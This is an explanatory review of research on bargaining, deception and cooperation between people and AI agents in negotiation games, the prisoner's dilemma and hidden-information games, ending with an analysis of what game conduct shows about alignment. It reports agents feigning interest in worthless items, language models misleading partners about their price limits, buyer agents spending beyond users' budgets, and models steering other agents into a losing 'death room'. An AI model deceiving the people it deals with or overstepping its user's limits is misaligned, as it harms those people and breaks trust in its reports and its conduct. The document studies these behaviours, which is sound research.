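Bargainers hide how much a deal is worth to them, though they usually have no hidden roles. Suppose a bicycle seller would accept anything above 40, and a buyer would pay up to 70. Economists call these limits reservation prices. They are private values, because each person knows only their own. Any price between 40 and 70 benefits both sides, and the difference of 30 is the surplus they can share. At 55, each gains 15, while at 45 the buyer gains 25 and the seller only 5.

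Being honest about one's limit can reduce one's expected gain. In a model by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose a bicycle is worth 70 to the buyer, who thinks the seller is equally likely to name any price from 40 to 70. An honest bid of 70 always succeeds, at an average price of 62.5, for an average gain of 7.5. A bid of 60 succeeds only two thirds of the time, but at an average price of 55, so the expected gain is 15 × 2/3 = 10. The buyer does better by understating their limit, and for the same reason the seller does better by overstating theirs.

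Bidding below one's true limit can hurt both sides. A buyer who would pay up to 70 but bids 60 will miss a deal with a seller whose limit is 65, although any price between 65 and 70 would have suited both. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both values are private, no voluntary bargaining rule can in general avoid all such losses.

A buyer who bids 60 for a bicycle isn't lying about their limit, because nobody takes a bid as a statement of the most the bidder would pay. Declining to reveal the limit may frustrate the seller, but it isn't a false statement either. A seller who claims to have paid 60 for a bicycle that cost 40 is lying about a fact, and a receipt could disprove the claim. A buyer who pretends to want the lock and lights, in order to give them up for a lower price, is feigning a preference. Outsiders can rarely prove this, since only the buyer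 knows what they want. Feigned preferences are much easier to detect in experiments, because the researchers decide how much each item is worth to each negotiator.

### Agents that learned to feign interest

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to negotiate with a partner in ordinary English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, which totaled 10 points. The values overlapped enough that the two sides could not both get everything they wanted, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree.

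Lewis and colleagues first trained the agents to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then trained some of them further with reinforcement learning, using the agent's final score against a fixed copy of the imitating agent as the reward. They kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. They also tested planning, in which the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sends the message with the highest average score.

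They tested the agents with people who believed that their partners were human. The scores below count failed negotiations as zero:

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |
| Two people together | 6.0 | 6.0 | 80.1% |

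The agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning was the only one that outscored its human partners. But it scored no more than the agent that only imitated people, because so many of its negotiations failed. Its tougher bargaining mostly made its partners worse off. Against the imitating agent, it had averaged 8.3 points and reached a deal 94.4 percent of the time, but people were more willing than the imitating agent to walk away with nothing than give in.

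Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later conceded it, though they do not say how often this happened. In their example, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It offered the person the ball in return for everything else, including four books it had no use for. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and conceded the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 points and the person 6.

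The agent feigned a preference for the books without making a false statement, because it never wrote that it valued them. The person came closer to lying when refusing the deal, by claiming that the ball would bring them nothing although it was worth 2 points. They may only have meant that 2 points were not enough.

Rewarding only the final deal is enough to produce this habit, because the score doesn't depend on whether the agent's requests match its values. Suppose an agent that asks for just the hats gets both half the time and one otherwise, so it averages 7.5 points. If asking for the books first raises its chance of getting both hats to 80 percent, it averages 9. Reinforcement learning makes all the agent's messages in a successful negotiation more likely, including the request for the books. An agent that plans by simulating its partner's responses can find the same trick without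 further training.

People were generally honest in the original dialogues, so imitation alone would be unlikely to produce deceptive messages. Lewis, who later worked on Cicero, and his colleagues did not build in deception. Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, an agent with planning intends the effect on its partner if it asks for the books because of how the partner is likely to respond. It is harder to say whether such an agent is feigning interest or just asking for as much as possible. It would help to compare how often the agents asked for items worthless to them when the partner wanted those items and when the partner did not.

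### People bargaining with language models

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides the closest comparison of human and AI opponents. In the experiment, 78 people at the University of Osaka played ten rounds each, in three groups of 26. One group bargained with other people, and the other two bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew it. In each round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's payoff to 60 percent of what it would have been, and the second player's to 40 percent. Participants received 500 yen plus 40 yen per point from one randomly chosen round, and earned 2,324 yen on average.

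In one of the two AI groups, the AI's points had no effect on anyone's pay. In the other, a participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid according to the earnings of an AI agent that had played against someone else.

| Result | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose points could benefit a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| First offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
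| First player's share of the payoffs, when a person went first | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 first offers to people, but in 9 of 130 to the AI. Each set of offers came from 26 participants, so the evidence is weaker than if 130 people had each made one offer. Still, the difference is in the direction expected from earlier research.

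Participants were no more likely to refuse a low offer from the AI than from a person. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often, so this result may depend on the game. Refusals became much rarer when the AI's points could benefit someone, but the change in first offers was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have been reluctant to destroy another person's earnings but unwilling to offer more for that person's sake.

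GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 first offers, close to what people offered each other. A player who cared only about money, and expected the same of the opponent, would have offered 16. People who had played against GPT-5.4 reported less anger and disappointment afterward than those who had played against a person. Both sides knew how much there was to divide and exchanged only offers, so GPT-5.4 had no private value to misstate. Its fair offers are therefore not evidence that it would be honest if it had one.

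Results can change with the rules of the negotiation. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people played retailers and negotiated wholesale prices with language models that played suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The models obtained higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) also call the evidence mixed on whether people bargain with AI agents as they do with each other.

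Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, studied what people thought of an AI buyer after negotiating with it. In two laboratory experiments with business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators, people played suppliers and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. When prompted to compete, the chatbot won bigger discounts, better payment terms and faster deals than when prompted to collaborate. But people trusted the competitive version less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. That matters little in a single sale but could harm a buyer's relationship with a regular supplier. Because the experiments compared two prompts, they don't show whether people would have trusted a human buyer more.

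People's own lies have been easier to study. Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, had 82 people divide items such as lamps and clocks with a scripted agent, and told some that it was a person and others that it was an AI. About a quarter of the participants lied, and those who did scored higher. The label made no significant difference to how often participants lied (p = 0.60). In Diplomacy, by contrast, people lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Jahan and Mell's agent behaved the same under both labels, so the extra lies to Cicero may have been a response to how it played rather than to its being an AI. But 82 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the label.

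### Telling an AI what one would hide from a rival

Refusing to reveal one's interests is honest, but it can prevent a better deal. A buyer with a deadline has good reason to hide it, because a seller who knew about it could demand more. The seller may also want a quick sale but hide this for the same reason, so neither proposes an early date.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tests whether a language model can help, as a confidential go-between, when negotiators hold back information that the other side could use against them. In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain, with a bonus for agreements that served their own interests. In one group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. At that point a buyer could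 safely tell the model about a deadline, because the seller could no longer use it to raise the price.

Pairs adopted the revised deal 87 percent of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms the original deals had left out. People in this group were more satisfied with their final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that people will use an AI go-between when it has no stake in the deal and they can refuse its proposal. The comparison group had no go-between, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have confided less in a human one.

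An AI can also bargain on someone's behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) used a trading game in which players could take advice from an AI or let it act for them, and the other players could not see whether they had done so. An offer made in a person's name might therefore have come from an AI, so it is hard to say whether the other players were relying on the person's honesty or the AI's.

### Separate groups of people and AI agents

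That trading game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Players in groups of three, each with private values for coloured chips, proposed trades to each other. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, who kept their gains in dollars, and then with AI-only groups that started from the same positions. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59 percent of the best possible total gain and the language models achieved up to 62 percent.

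The two groups reached similar totals but bargained differently. GPT-4o agents proposed trades that gave the other side a lot, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted them. People proposed more even divisions, but other people rejected them more often. The two groups never bargained with each other, so it is unclear whether the agents would have done as well with people, who might have noticed their generosity and asked for more.

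An agent can also weaken its own bargaining position by revealing too much. In the tests reported in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers that ran on small OpenAI models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early. This honesty came from a failure to follow instructions, and a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

### Dishonesty that brought no better deals

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty directly in AI-only bargaining. Copies of the same language model played buyer and seller for goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the asking price. In some games both sides knew each other's limits, and in others only one did. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with 80 games per model in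 each condition.

One of the five models, GPT-5.2, also acted as the judge and rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, that side's average rating was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this systematic dishonesty, but a typical agent was closer to misleading its partner than to lying outright. In one game, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price barely above cost. Uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, between weighing claims critically and tending to trust them.

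Even so, the uninformed side got the better deal. Uninformed buyers took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, and uninformed sellers took 62 to 68 percent. When both sides knew everything, the split was roughly even. In the bicycle example, a buyer who took 70 percent would pay about 49. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller should know how high a price it can demand.

The opening prices explain much of this. In about two thirds of games, the uninformed agent opened with a price that the other side could not accept. For example, a buyer who doesn't know that the seller's limit is 40 might start at 30. The informed agents opened more moderately and conceded more, so not knowing the other side's limit had the same effect as bargaining hard. The informed agents might have got even less without their misleading messages, so this doesn't prove that the messages were useless.

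When the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the profits of a small model, Qwen3-8B, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer, as Lewis and colleagues had found nine years earlier with much simpler agents. When buyer and seller trained together, the results favoured the seller and the total gains fell below those of the untrained model.

For people, the most useful finding is probably that several current models mislead a partner about their limits when their only task is to bargain well. The uninformed models came out ahead because they opened aggressively, whatever the other side claimed. A person might not do as well, since someone who believed the seller's account of its costs and opened at 55 would give up much of that advantage.

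In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents negotiate sales of cars, electronics and property with each other. Stronger models got better deals, and some buyer agents spent more than their users' budgets allowed. A person who lets an AI agent bargain for them therefore has to trust it to follow instructions, and still has to worry about how honest the other side is.

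### Knowing whom to distrust

Repeated negotiations give players a chance to learn who is reliable. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of projects, with five issues to settle in each. A deal needed the support of four of the five agents, and one agent secretly wanted the talks to fail.

After each negotiation, the agents updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other participant. One method counts good and bad behaviour and, in its simplest form, sets trust to

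(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

where g is the number of good observations and b the number of bad ones. An agent with no record starts at 1/2, and one with eight good observations and two bad ones has a score of 0.75. The version in the study also gave less weight to older evidence.

The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the prompt also explained how to use the trust scores. One reason may be that if the saboteur votes against a deal, all four of the other agents have to support it. They still need to find terms that suit every one of them, and the trust scores don't show what those terms are.

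More agreements would not always have been better. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning off reached a deal in 99.5 percent of negotiations, but often because an agent accepted terms worse than no deal.

People might make better use of what they learn about each other than the agents did. The agents carried only their trust scores from one negotiation to the next, whereas a person would also remember what the others had wanted and why a proposal had failed. People who spotted the saboteur could ignore that player's objections, but they would still need a deal that won all four remaining votes.

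## How people act when they know the other player is a machine

Cooperation between a person and an AI agent also depends on the person, who may behave differently after learning that the other player is a machine. For example, people lied to Cicero more often than to each other, though perhaps because of how it played. In simpler games, researchers can more easily tell whether people are reacting to the partner being a machine rather than to how it plays, because they can keep its behaviour much the same and change only what people know about it.

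### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the points in one recent version, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

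Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, it earns 37 points instead of 30, and if the partner defects, it earns 17 instead of 0. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 17 each when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

Future rounds can make cooperation worthwhile. If there is an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner plays Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, or 150 on average, while one who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, or 105 on average. Against this partner, always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 35 percent.

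The partner might instead be someone who always defects. A player who uses Grim Trigger against them can expect 68 points, 17 fewer than by defecting from the start. Cooperating could therefore gain the player 45 points or lose them 17. By Coleman's condition, it is worthwhile if the chance of the better partner is above 17/62, or 27 percent.

Players who learn that their partner is a machine may be less willing to cooperate. They may doubt that the machine will recognise an offer to cooperate, or may not expect it to retaliate. Players who feel no guilt about exploiting a machine also have less reason to pass up the extra points from defecting.

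### An algorithm that cooperates when it can talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first compared 25 algorithms in all-AI games. The best overall was S++, which switches between ready-made strategies, some of which offer a fair deal and punish a partner who breaks it. S++ keeps an aspiration level, α, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that might reach it. After following one strategy for m rounds, it changes the level to

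λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

where R is its average payoff in those rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A run of poor results therefore lowers its aspirations.

S++ quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but in four repeated games it and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, which adds "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. At the start of each round, S# can send messages from a fixed list that describe the strategy it is following. It also favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

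In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, through an interface that hid who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. Participants took S# for a person about as often as they did real people, even though it sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise.

Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than any pairing that included a person. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. S# usually did what its messages said it would do because it based them on its plans. It followed a strategy for several rounds, unlike Cicero, which replanned after every message.

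S# is good evidence that a machine can cooperate with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. But its partners did not know it was a machine, and it depended heavily on messages. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them.

### Bots that people took for people

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without messages, half with another person and half with the bot S++. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite, so 180 people thought a human partner was a bot and 160 thought a bot was human. This separates the effect of believing that a partner is a machine from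 the effect of how the partner plays.

Overall, people cooperated 46 percent of the time with bots and 41 percent with people. Bots that passed as human drew the most cooperation, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time while S++ kept it steady. When people knew that S++ was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, and its advantage disappeared. Once identified as a bot, S++ drew as much cooperation as human partners only late in the game, after cooperation between people had fallen.

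The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after allowing for what the partner had done so far. The gap lasted through all 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that people seemed to do better if they treated it like a human. This advice had essentially no effect.

Part of the lasting gap may have come from S++ itself. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell further when people knew it was a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so people's early reluctance may have made it a worse partner. People who cooperated less with bots also tended to earn less (a correlation of 0.58), so their caution probably didn't help them.

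### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they are more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations with games that people played only once. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

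In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. Karpus and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. In Chicken, defecting pays against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator beats them but earns only 50 points instead of 100. The table shows how often people cooperated:

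| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

The largest difference was among second players in the Trust game, who knew that their partner had already trusted them. Before learning the first player's choice, they were about as likely to expect cooperation from an AI (83 percent) as from a person (79 percent).

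The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less certain. They were significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.028 and 0.025) but would just miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests. In Stag Hunt, people would have had to give up points to beat the machine. The difference in that game was small and could easily be chance, which suggests that people did not simply want to beat the machine.

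In another game, the second player could take a risk that brought them no extra benefit but gave the first player a chance to do better. When a person had taken this risk, 43 percent of first players rewarded it by sharing the gains equally. When an AI had taken it, only 22 percent shared equally, and the rest took everything. Those who took everything from an AI reported much less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

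### A comparison with Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Second players in the Trust game cooperated 66 percent of the time with people and 56 percent with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41 and 42 percent.

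The paper has only weak evidence for its conclusion that people in Japan do not exploit AI. The researchers calculated that their study would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting the difference they observed there if it were real. The paper has better evidence that exploitation is less common in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game (p = 0.006). In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance. The researchers also cite a UK study that found the same tendency to exploit machines as in the United States.

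Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a person and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty as those who had exploited a person.

### What people expect of language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to choose 50 does best by choosing a number well below 50, and a lower one still if the others reason the same way. Players who reason perfectly and expect the others to do so too all choose 0.

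The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 percent against students to 15.3 percent against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize, although the game gives players no joint benefit from doing so.

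Both models actually chose 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. The students always faced people first, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the relevant game against people, the difference in averages was no longer significant. The models were early ones, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, so the result is evidence about what people expected in 2024 rather than what models do now.

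### Talking to the machine first

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat freely with a language model before playing with it. In their laboratory experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs in the first table and an 80 percent chance of another round. Most played with GPT-5.2, in three groups: one could not chat with it, one could chat before each game, and one could chat before every round. A fourth group played with other people and could chat before every round.

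People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent with a chat before each game and 85 percent with a chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat per game was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for further chats to repair. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

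With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other. The difference was of borderline statistical significance and faded in the last three games, but it is still good evidence that knowing a partner is a machine doesn't always reduce cooperation. The experiment did not have people play each other without chat, so it does not show whether chatting removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines or whether there was none to begin with.

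People also seemed to use different strategies with GPT-5.2 than with human partners. With human partners, an estimated 40 percent of players used Tit-for-Tat, the most common strategy, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With GPT-5.2, 40 percent seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 percent with human partners. These estimates are uncertain because players whose partners never defect have no chance to show how they would respond to defection.

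### Machines in groups

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, formed groups of three people and a simple bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared account. They multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the contributor.

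The label made no significant difference among the 236 participants in the final sample. An unplanned further test indicated that any effect on the average contribution was smaller than 5 tokens. People responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label didn't matter because players saw only the group's total, not who had contributed what. Another possible reason is that this game offers no way to exploit the bot alone, since someone who keeps their tokens takes as much from each of the two other people as from the bot.

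The middle school students in DoppelBot knew that half the players in the chat were AI doubles, but not which ones. Schumacher and colleagues note that this made the students suspicious in a way that people in ordinary online conversations are not.

The students worked together more as they gained experience. Messages coordinating votes rose from 12.6 to 24.4 percent of those the researchers classified, while irrelevant or chaotic messages fell from 37.7 to 9 percent. One student told the others not to answer questions, apparently so that any player who did would stand out. Some students found their doubles frightening, especially when one used the slang phrase "no cap", which no one had taught it. Two researchers who later read the full transcripts identified the doubles about 92 percent of the time on both days, which suggests that the students did not vote better on the second day because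 the doubles had become easier to spot.

### Guilt, retaliation and understanding

A lack of guilt has the most direct evidence among the possible reasons people treat machines more harshly. Americans exploited an AI more often than a human and felt less guilty about it, while in Japan neither difference was clear. But participants reported their guilt after choosing, and only those who had exploited the other player could report feeling guilty about it. Those most prone to guilt may have cooperated for that reason, so these ratings can't show that guilt caused the difference in behavior.

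If people feel no guilt because a machine has nothing to lose, they should treat it better when its earnings go to someone. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, but people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Fu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, people rejected fewer low offers from GPT-5.4 when its points could benefit another participant, but did not offer it more.

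Fear of retaliation can't explain results from one-shot games, because the other player has no chance to retaliate. It could still matter in longer games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested that people lied to Cicero because they did not expect it to hold a grudge. That expectation would be wrong for some machines. GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than people did. S++ also punishes repeated defection, yet people who knew it was a bot still cooperated less with it over 50 rounds.

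Doubts about whether machines understand the game explain the evidence less well. People expected AI partners to cooperate about as often as human ones, and some of the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study overestimated how well language models reasoned. The large effect of conversation with GPT-5.2 could come from people checking that the model understands, but conversation also makes people cooperate more with each other, so the effect may have nothing to do with doubts about machines.

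Karpus and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people see a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, and a machine's as merely what someone programmed it to do. They could then be confident that a machine understands the game and will cooperate, and still feel no obligation to return the favour. None of these experiments tests that idea directly.

### Whether to tell people

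If people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, hiding this fact could benefit everyone in the game, including the people deceived. But the deception also denies those people the choice of whether to deal with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people affected must make this choice, yet a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They suggest instead that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance.

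Karpus and colleagues compare hiding a bot's identity to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen. They acknowledge that the screen makes hiring fairer to the musicians, whereas nobody owes fairness to a bot, and hiding what it is may conflict with respect for the people it meets. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hopes that "we default to a right to know in most situations", or at least in those where people could be harmed. Karpus and colleagues add that people who are never sure whether they are dealing with a machine might begin to exploit other people more.

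Researchers face a related problem, because telling participants about an AI can change the behaviour they want to measure. The main studies have handled this differently:

| What people knew while playing | Studies |
|---|---|
| Not that an AI was playing | Cicero's 2022 league; GRAIL in Avalon; the 2017 bargaining agents of Lewis and colleagues |
| Not whether a particular partner was a person | Crandall and colleagues; the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues |
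| That an AI was present, but not which player | Diplodocus; Cicero in the games of Wongkamjan and colleagues; the Mafia agent of Eckhaus and colleagues; DoppelBot |
| Which player was an AI | DeepRole in Avalon; piKL3 in repeated Hanabi games; GPT-5.4 in bargaining; Karpus and colleagues; Anwar and Georgalos |
| For some participants, something false | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues; Mutzner and colleagues; the bargaining study by Jahan and Mell |

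An AI that people take for a person may do less well once they know it is an AI. Cicero's score in the 2022 league is therefore good evidence of how it played among people who did not suspect an AI, but weaker evidence of how an AI would do if people knew what it was. Cicero still won most of its later games against people who knew a computer was playing, but those games included several copies of it.

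Researchers can tell participants that an AI is present without saying which player it is. This respects their choice to take part and still hides the agent, which seems a reasonable compromise for games like Diplomacy and Mafia, but it also makes participants suspicious of each other. To isolate the effect of labelling a player as human or machine, researchers have to give some participants false information, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did, or at least leave them uncertain.

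Hiding that a player is a machine may also help less now that machines can hold a conversation. The bot that lost its advantage when people knew it was a machine could not talk, whereas people who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it at least as much as with each other. But Anwar and Georgalos did not test a version that passed as human, so people might have cooperated even more if they had not known.

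## What conduct in a game can and cannot show about alignment

Park and colleagues conclude from Cicero that even when people try to build honest AI systems, the systems "can still unexpectedly learn to deceive". Someone else could conclude from the same agent that honest design works, since most of its messages matched its plans and it apparently broke promises no more often than people did. Both conclusions use conduct in a game to predict what AI systems will do elsewhere, which requires premises that the game alone can't supply.

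### Two arguments

The argument from deception to misalignment has three premises:

1. The agent caused false beliefs in other players because this helped it towards a goal.
2. Neither the rules of the game nor the agent's instructions permitted this.
3. The conduct came from a disposition that the agent keeps outside the game.

If all three premises hold, people should expect the agent to deceive them elsewhere too, against the wishes of those who built or use it. The argument doesn't require the agent to have malice or even beliefs. Even without the premise about a lasting disposition, an agent that deceives when its developers meant it to be honest is misaligned within the game. That premise is needed only to extend the conclusion beyond the game.

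The argument from promise-keeping to trustworthiness runs in parallel:

1. The agent kept its promises to other players.
2. It could have gained by breaking some of them, with a fair chance of getting away with it.
3. Whatever made it keep them also operates outside the game.

A record of kept promises means little unless the agent was tempted to break them. DeepMind's Learned Deviator kept 99.8 percent of its peace contracts, but only because it rarely stood to gain by breaking them. Even a clean record under real temptation leaves room for doubt. If an agent breaks its word with probability p each time it is tempted, it keeps n promises in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5 percent, it would keep 60 in a row about one time in twenty, so a clean record of that length can't quite rule out a 5 percent rate, which would matter a great deal to someone relying on the agent every day. The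 calculation also assumes that later temptations resemble the earlier ones.

A single confirmed lie refutes the claim that an agent never lies, but it provides almost no information about how often the agent lies or to whom.

### Establishing that the agent deceived

Not every false statement or apparent broken promise is deception. The count of Cicero's promises included false alarms, and honest agents in Avalon made errors.

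Experimenters can rule out some mistakes by checking what an agent knows. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this in simulated customer service. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund to the original payment method. They scored the conversation for deception only if the model had answered correctly.

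A game can do something similar by giving one player a secret. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents chose among four rooms, with no people playing. Three rooms hold food and one is a "death room", and only one agent, the informed agent, knows which is which. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses 1 point. Nobody gave the informed agent a deceptive role or told it to deceive.

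The payoffs nevertheless give the informed agent a reason to keep quiet. If all the agents avoid the death room and spread out as well as they can, two of them have to share a room, and the group earns 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, an average of 1.5 each. If another agent walks into the death room, the remaining three can have a food room each. The informed agent then gets 2 points, while the group's total falls to 5. It could also get 2 points without deception, by warning the others and claiming a room for itself.

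Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games. Casey and colleagues classified 73 percent of the games as deceptive, with rates from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Their definition of deception includes silence, and Grok 4.6 either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room in 69 percent of its games. Opus 5 went further and proposed the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its games. But they placed only one of the 392 games in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Each game had a single label, so some of the proposals may also have included false statements. The experiment is good evidence that these models will let others come to harm in a game for a small gain, but much weaker evidence that they will lie outright.

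### Who gave permission

The rules of hidden-role games permit players to lie about their roles, so we can't infer from such lies that an AI is misaligned. Cui and colleagues ask anyone who uses their Werewolf results to distinguish deception in a game role from real-world lying.

Diplomacy is a harder case because its rules allow lying, but Cicero's developers meant it to be honest. If Cicero lies, the other players can't fairly object, since they joined knowing that rivals lie, but its developers can, because they set a stricter standard. An agent that lies against its developers' wishes is misaligned to that extent, even if the game allows lying. A poker program that bluffs as designed can be aligned even if it deceives people far more often.

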